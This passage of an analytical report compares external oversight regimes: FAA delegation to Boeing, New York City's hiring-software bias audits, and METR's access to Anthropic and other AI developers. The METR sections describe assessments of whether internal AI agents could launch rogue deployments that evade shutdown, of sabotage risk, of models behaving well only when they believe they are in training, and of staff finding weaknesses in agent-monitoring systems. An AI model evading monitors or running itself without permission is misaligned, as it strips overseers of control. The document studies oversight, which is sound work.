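Boeing surveyed its delegates in November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height, and a whistleblower later gave the committee the results. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% had perceived undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Their comments blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing's chief executive emphasized another result, that 97% understood how to report pressure. Delegates who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer, but even if nobody else had felt any, the 39% would amount to about 200 people, or roughly one in seven of all delegates.

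FAA employees also felt pressure. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 1,814 of 7,147 people responded. Among respondents in the certification service, 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54% thought the agency delegated work inappropriately. Among all respondents, 69% were comfortable reporting a safety concern, but 49% doubted that anyone would address it.

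They had some reason for doubt. When the FAA was certifying Boeing's earlier 787, one of the agency's engineers proposed enclosing the lithium batteries in steel. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who approved the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a vented steel container. On the MAX, senior FAA managers overruled a large group of specialists and a review panel who feared that debris from a broken engine could cut the cable to the rudder. Making Boeing's delegates more independent would not have changed either decision, because the FAA's managers had heard the objections from their own staff.

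### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including how systems that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command can fail. Before the agency delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve each new delegate. Neither the company nor the agency may stop delegates and FAA staff from talking to each other, and supervisors who threaten or harass delegates face civil penalties. These rules would have made it much harder for Boeing to withhold the ten-second result.

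The law was less successful at protecting delegates' careers. An expert panel it created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

By then another MAX had failed. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair and left no record of it. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training and supervision of factory staff, and faulted the FAA for not making the company fix repeated problems of the same kind.

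The FAA, not Boeing's delegates, had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, as it had for every MAX since 2019. Taking back the final check did not help, because the mistake happened earlier and a cabin wall hid the missing bolts.

The FAA grounded similar aircraft, sent more inspectors to the factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month. The cap was a choke-point control, and it hurt Boeing far more than the agency's fines had. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations with Boeing for an initial $12 million; Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

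Boeing has since regained most of what it lost. In May 2025 the FAA granted a three-year renewal of Boeing's general authority to use delegates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, on alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). The FAA raised the production cap to 42 aircraft a month in October. Boeing said it had used safety guidelines and performance goals set with the FAA to make sure it was ready, and the agency said its oversight would not change (Fortune, 2025). On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy.

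The FAA (2026) based that last step on eight months of inspections, which it said found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. The two issued them in alternating weeks, a sensible design because it compared the same factories over the same period. But the announcement gave no figures, and everyone involved knew that Boeing was being evaluated. The company had a strong reason to do well, since Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes regaining regulators' trust as crucial to raising production. The comparison also covered only the sign-off of finished aircraft. As Airways points out, the decision does not let Boeing certify designs, and MCAS was a design failure. The FAA plans to use the time it saves to look for problems earlier in production, which is where the door plug went wrong.

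### Why the FAA still delegates

The people designing a new airliner know the most about it. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying it took 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. Two dozen FAA engineers overseeing five Boeing programmes could not have done that alone. To replace Boeing's 1,500 delegates, the agency would have to hire many of them away from the company, and their knowledge would become outdated once they stopped working on new designs.

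Aviation's safety record also counts in favour of delegation. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. That total excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. The record is better evidence for the older form of delegation, because regulators had approved most of the airliners flying in those years before the company-run system was fully in place in 2009. The FAA certified both the 787 and the MAX under the new system, and later grounded both.

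### Inspectors who depend on the company

Boeing's delegates knew the aircraft well enough to ask the right questions, about its reliance on a single sensor and about repeated activation, which an outsider on a short visit might have missed. But colleagues could settle a delegate's doubts before the FAA heard them, and delegates risked almost nothing by staying silent, because silence broke no rule. Inspectors inside a company should therefore be required to report serious doubts as well as violations, and be able to do so without going through the company's managers. Someone outside the company should also set their pay and promotion. Embedded evaluators at AI companies usually have another employer, which protects their salaries, but they still need the company's permission to stay.

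A regulator's dependence on the company for knowledge is harder to remove. The FAA gave most of its attention to new features and relied heavily on Boeing to identify them. An agency needs enough experts of its own to choose what to examine and to read the raw test results. It also has to find out when the product changes. The FAA's training group agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual because it had the earlier, weaker version in mind. An approval should lapse when the company changes the approved product, and AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft.

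## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of some of the software employers use to screen job applicants. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), so it is one of the few AI audit mandates with a record to examine. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their software, whereas Boeing could not exempt the 737 MAX from certification rules.

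### What the law requires

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough for job applicants, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law.

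The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as in company accounting. The auditor may not work for either business, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

The rules also leave much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors must work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The one compulsory calculation needs only a table of applicants' sex, race and results. An auditor can complete it without examining the software, so a bias audit of this kind is closer to an evaluation than to a full audit.

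### The impact ratio

Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, divided by the selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool moves 100 men and 42 women forward. The selection rates are 50% and 42%.

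Women's impact ratio = 42% ÷ 50% = 0.84

The men's ratio is 1 because men are selected at the highest rate. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

A ratio of 0.84 looks reassuring, but the same 300 people might have applied for two different jobs:

| | Men moved forward | Women moved forward | Women's impact ratio |
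|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 | 10 of 50 | 0.50 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 32 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |

New York City lets auditors pool data across jobs and even across employers. A tool could select men at twice the rate of women for one job, and the combined figure could hide it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's own worked example appears to merge everything. An employer may rely on pooled results if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found apparently identical results in the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue's tools. Someone applying to one of these companies could not tell from its report how the tool treated applicants there.

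Missing answers can also distort the ratio. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of the ratio. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and their impact ratio 0.70. If the tool instead moved all 20 forward, women would have a higher selection rate than men.

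Gerchick and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 116 published audits, all they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several it was missing for most applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

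For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants may interview few women, even if half of all women score above the median. Auditors may use test data where real data are scarce. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator, which could reveal nothing about the tool. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. The calculation does not cover age or disability. Even an accurate ratio does not show why groups fared differently, or whether the people selected can do the job.

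### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The searches and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

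These numbers do not show that the other employers were breaking the law. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and some may not have used such software. Others may have sent their notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. The main obstacle to finding out is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and need not tell anyone what they decided.

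The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software but have different duties. One that ranks applicants mainly by the software's score needs an audit, while one that says it gives the score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion does not. Outsiders cannot check whether the second company's claim is true.

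Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. It had no audit to post, so from outside it looked the same as a company ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which the public cannot tell how many employers are breaking the law.

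Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before using a covered tool, and that the city publish all audits in one place. This would make audits much easier to find, but an employer that considered itself exempt would still not register one. A stronger rule would require every employer that uses screening software to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it does not need one. The city could then check the explanations and penalise false ones.

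### What a bad result triggers

Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit finds a large disparity can publish the figures and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A rejected applicant could also use a published audit as evidence in a lawsuit.

Publishing a bad audit can expose an employer to a discrimination case, a risk it may avoid by hiding the audit. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the yearly maximum at $547,500, though the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying that maximum would expect to pay about $5,500, far less than it might lose in a discrimination case.

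Some evidence suggests that employers withhold audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups, and did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. In the reports that remained public, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level.

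Some employers do disclose bad figures. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, which is a federal warning sign. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so half the audits can include a low ratio even if only a small share of all ratios are low. Local Law 144 did not require any of these employers to act on the warning sign. Federal follow-up has also become less likely since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone.

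### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had looked at 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the same counts.

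The 17 were possible breaches that nobody had yet fully investigated. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison shows how carefully the department read those reports but doesn't cover employers that posted none. The Comptroller found that the department had neither used its workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office, although both were available to it.

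The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants would have trouble complaining about software they did not know an employer was using. The department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which they would normally learn from the notice or audit that the employer had failed to post.

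Before the review, DCWP told the City Council that it had not received many complaints and would take "an education-first approach". In reply to the Comptroller, it said that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The point about resources is reasonable for a city agency with many laws to enforce. The claim about non-compliance is weak, because the department had hardly looked for evidence and most of the test complaints had been misdirected.

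The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, expert help with reviewing audits, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the department had no legal power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller concluded that it did have this power but rarely used it.

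### Since the Comptroller's report

Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities, alongside pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

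A more active department could find more missing or defective audits. Local Law 144 would still give it no power to make an employer fix or drop a biased tool. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it keeps the existing definition of a covered tool.

Employers have practical objections to the audit law. It makes them alone responsible for the audit, but most lease their software from vendors, who hold the training data and know how the tool works. Employers that publish a bad result also get no protection from lawsuits. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies not to assume that their existing audits comply, and to consider having outside counsel review them under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential.

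Business groups are also resisting further rules. Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce on a package of new city AI bills in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, asked the Council for precise definitions and clear standards before enforcement begins. A precise definition would also help inspectors if it depended on something they could observe, such as whether an employer uses software to score applicants, rather than on how much weight the employer says it gives the score.

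## METR's reviews inside Anthropic and other AI companies

No law entitles METR, a non-profit evaluator, to inspect anything, yet it sees far more than New York's bias auditors need to see. In 2026 Anthropic showed it training metrics, internal forecasts and test scores for unreleased models. The agreements METR negotiates with each company determine what it may see and publish, and they changed a lot between 2025 and late 2026.

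METR is funded by donations rather than fees. However, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the companies give it free tokens, the units of text in which they measure use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026.

### Reports that needed the company's approval

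Some of METR's early agreements required it to submit reports to the company for review and approval. Its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared with passages removed. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed them: details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said the removals had not affected the conclusions, but readers could not check this for themselves.

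That autumn Anthropic let METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both drafts, so METR could see what Anthropic planned to withhold. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted text, and found the report's evidence generally clear.

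Both reviews started from an argument Anthropic had written and relied largely on evidence Anthropic had picked. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is broader, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assesses whether the AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited reasoning that the model writes out as it works, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with each one which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report itself.

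METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to find and shut them down. METR expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months.

The companies could not veto the joint report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made small corrections and additions in response. Other terms favoured the companies. Until a company approved disclosing its private information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce its departure. A company could also redact or anonymise private information about itself, and METR mentioned this publicly only where it judged the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

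The option to leave silently weakens the report even though all four companies stayed. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. The option also gives any company some leverage, including one that stays, since METR knew it could lose a quarter of its evidence by pressing one participant too hard.

METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced both its offer of a silent exit and how rarely it fought redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out the weak claims may have mattered little to readers, since any careful author would do the same. The lack of comparisons was a greater loss, because a regulator or a large customer would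 want to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring.

### A critical review in May

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how badly people judge such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

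METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because by May it had run its own tests on Opus 4.6 and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anyone who read only that METR agreed would have missed its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote an updated review to match. It published both versions and told readers to rely on the original. Other evaluators should copy this practice. Otherwise, a company could correct its report after a critical review, and the public would see only the corrected report and a milder review, with no sign of the original errors.

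Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence it had not published, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but its review did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. Anthropic said it would admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power.

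METR's team came first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says that some of what it knows could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, so instead of publishing this material, it shows it to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

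Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI models can mislead, for instance when a model behaves well only because it believes it is in training. They should also hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder to meet because its six staff work in Anthropic's offices with Anthropic's equipment.

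Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have been partners since December 2025 in bringing Claude to business customers, so Accenture profits when those customers trust Claude. After the Enron scandal, Congress banned most arrangements of that sort between accounting firms and the companies they audit.

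METR's rights did not grow in a straight line, as four of its engagements show.

| Engagement | What METR could examine | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | The model and some of its reasoning | Review the report before publication |
| Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | The best internal models and private information on their use | Leave silently or redact its own information, but not veto the joint report |
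| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | One internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any passage |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews, but no unreleased models | Refuse requests and redact non-public information, but not change the conclusions |

The October review looks like a step backwards because its authors agreed to it before Anthropic announced the new access. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

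### The assessment of 5 November

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI itself contributed to any acceleration. AI's contribution matters because each better model could help build the next one even faster.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend the stronger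 protection of a compulsory waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor.

METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It worked from records and what staff told it. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees, because it let METR place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

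Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate as low as 1.3 times the earlier one or as high as 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that software or another AI model can grade. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

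The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed among the test questions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors'.

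METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, then by that guess AI would account for 8 of the extra 10 points, and other causes, such as hiring, for 2. Interviews gave some support to both explanations. One researcher recalled skipping experiments that took a day or two to program, and said that people now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this little weight, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day must still wait for the results, and all ten may fail.

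METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. But companies also use computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that AI-assisted researchers would have more ideas to test, and so Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli borrows a simple model of the process:

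progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With these exponents, doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, while doubling both labour and research compute makes it 100% faster. When Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. This would strengthen the case for rules that limit research compute. But the effect of the extra chips could still be attributed to AI if Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers more productive. Determining how much each input contributed would require Anthropic's own record of its research compute.

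METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, even though the company had listed the split among the things it wanted outsiders to monitor. The check would not have answered Tadepalli directly, but it would have provided some of the missing numbers.

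### Disagreement over the August risk report

Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 public risk report that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and had significantly sped up its research. But it did not yet believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

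The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

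METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July had been low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as Chan and Huamani quote it. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

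A reader of the public report could not have found this problem. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of an estimate just under 2, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt about whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR found the discrepancy because it had both versions, which is a good reason to show evaluators the unedited text even when they cannot publish it.

### Anthropic's redactions and Parliament's request

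Two months after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding that AI development was accelerating inside the company. But it redacted most of METR's best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and reported that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what the company had asked it to hide. It also said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

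Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, made the same argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is believable, because a method that improves Claude would probably improve a competitor's model too, and spreading it would speed up the industry that Anthropic says should slow down. But the same argument could justify removing almost any detailed evidence about a company's progress.

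On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full text and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. Anthropic again cited commercial sensitivity and the danger of accelerating others. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

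Commons committees can demand papers but have little means of enforcing a demand, especially against a company based abroad. The US Congress has stronger powers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

METR published its analysis of the test scores, including the alternative assumptions and the scores of unreleased models, so a statistician can dispute how it fitted the trend. But nobody outside can test the unreleased models to confirm their scores. The public evidence also supports a doubling less strongly than everything METR saw, since several reasonable analyses of the scores give a much smaller acceleration. The team's confidence in a figure near 2 therefore depends partly on material that readers cannot inspect, as does its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.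 Readers also cannot fully check what is perhaps the most worrying finding in the assessment, that no shortage of data or computing power was holding Anthropic back, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, already works with Anthropic. It could read the missing evidence in confidence and tell the committee whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions. White mentions the institute in the letter but does not offer such a review.

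### The four AI Assurance Levels

METR's November work went deeper than most outside evaluations of AI companies, but that does not mean it could have caught a company that was lying. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 help to distinguish how deep an evaluation goes from whether it could detect such deception. Three METR employees were among the paper's many authors.

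At level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires auditors to see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risk across the organisation. Level 3 auditors take even less for granted, and level 4 auditors can rule out company deception serious enough to change their conclusions. The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It says levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

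The November assessment falls between levels 1 and 2. METR had much of the access of level 2. It read internal data that few outsiders see, and used a private report to correct the impression left by a public one. But it examined only one question about one company, while level 2 calls for a broad view of the company's risks. METR also depended on Anthropic to produce the records, could not insist when Anthropic refused a request, and had to go without its planned check on compute. The pilot with four companies came closer to level 2 in scope, because METR looked at whole organisations and tested their internal models, but it relied on information that the companies had chosen to provide.

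Neither exercise approached level 4. If Anthropic had withheld an unfavourable set of test scores, METR might have noticed a gap in the dates or heard about it in an interview, but it had no reliable way to find out. There is no evidence that the company did this, but a government deciding whether to permit a new model would want more assurance than a company's good faith.

Reviewers can rely less on a company's claims about a safeguard if they attack it themselves. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where its employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but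 Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. METR could test the fixes by attacking the patched system, if OpenAI invited it back.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that there is yet enough agreed science about losing control of AI to audit against. Cotra's essay proposes that outside investigators produce much more evidence, forming and testing hypotheses as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and researchers outside the companies, who gain less from going fast, could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they did excellent work or were too friendly to the company.

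The November assessment fell short of that standard, largely because of its redactions. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable and offers METR's inquiry into an incident at Hugging Face as a better example. METR described its methods but not its prompts, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the results about as well as METR's own staff.

The November work also supports Cotra's point about the science. METR's team saw the redacted evidence and still disagreed, and Anthropic's researchers, who had even more information, had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Giving everyone the full report would have let more people find mistakes, though it would not have produced a single answer. Tadepalli used an economic argument based on the public text to identify a possible flaw in the 80% figure, but the data that could test the argument stayed inside the company.

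But METR could do parts of its work without settled science. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that a public statement left out a doubt included in the private version. These are ordinary audit findings, and it would be a mistake to treat such checks as a certificate of safety.

### The evaluator's own security

An evaluator that knows a company's secrets becomes a target for people who want them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, leaving evaluators without the information to do their work properly. Their study had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. It sorts the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues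 after the job has ended. It rates how serious each danger is for six kinds of access, from sending a model questions to reaching its internals, training data and computing infrastructure. Controls can therefore match the access, with far fewer precautions for someone who only sends questions to a public model than for someone who can copy a model's weights.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available AI models through METR's account, and later probed the parts of its computer systems that are reachable from the internet. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It published an account of both incidents in August, the same month it began collecting data at Anthropic for the November assessment. Someone trying to steal Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress might reasonably have considered METR an easier target than Anthropic.

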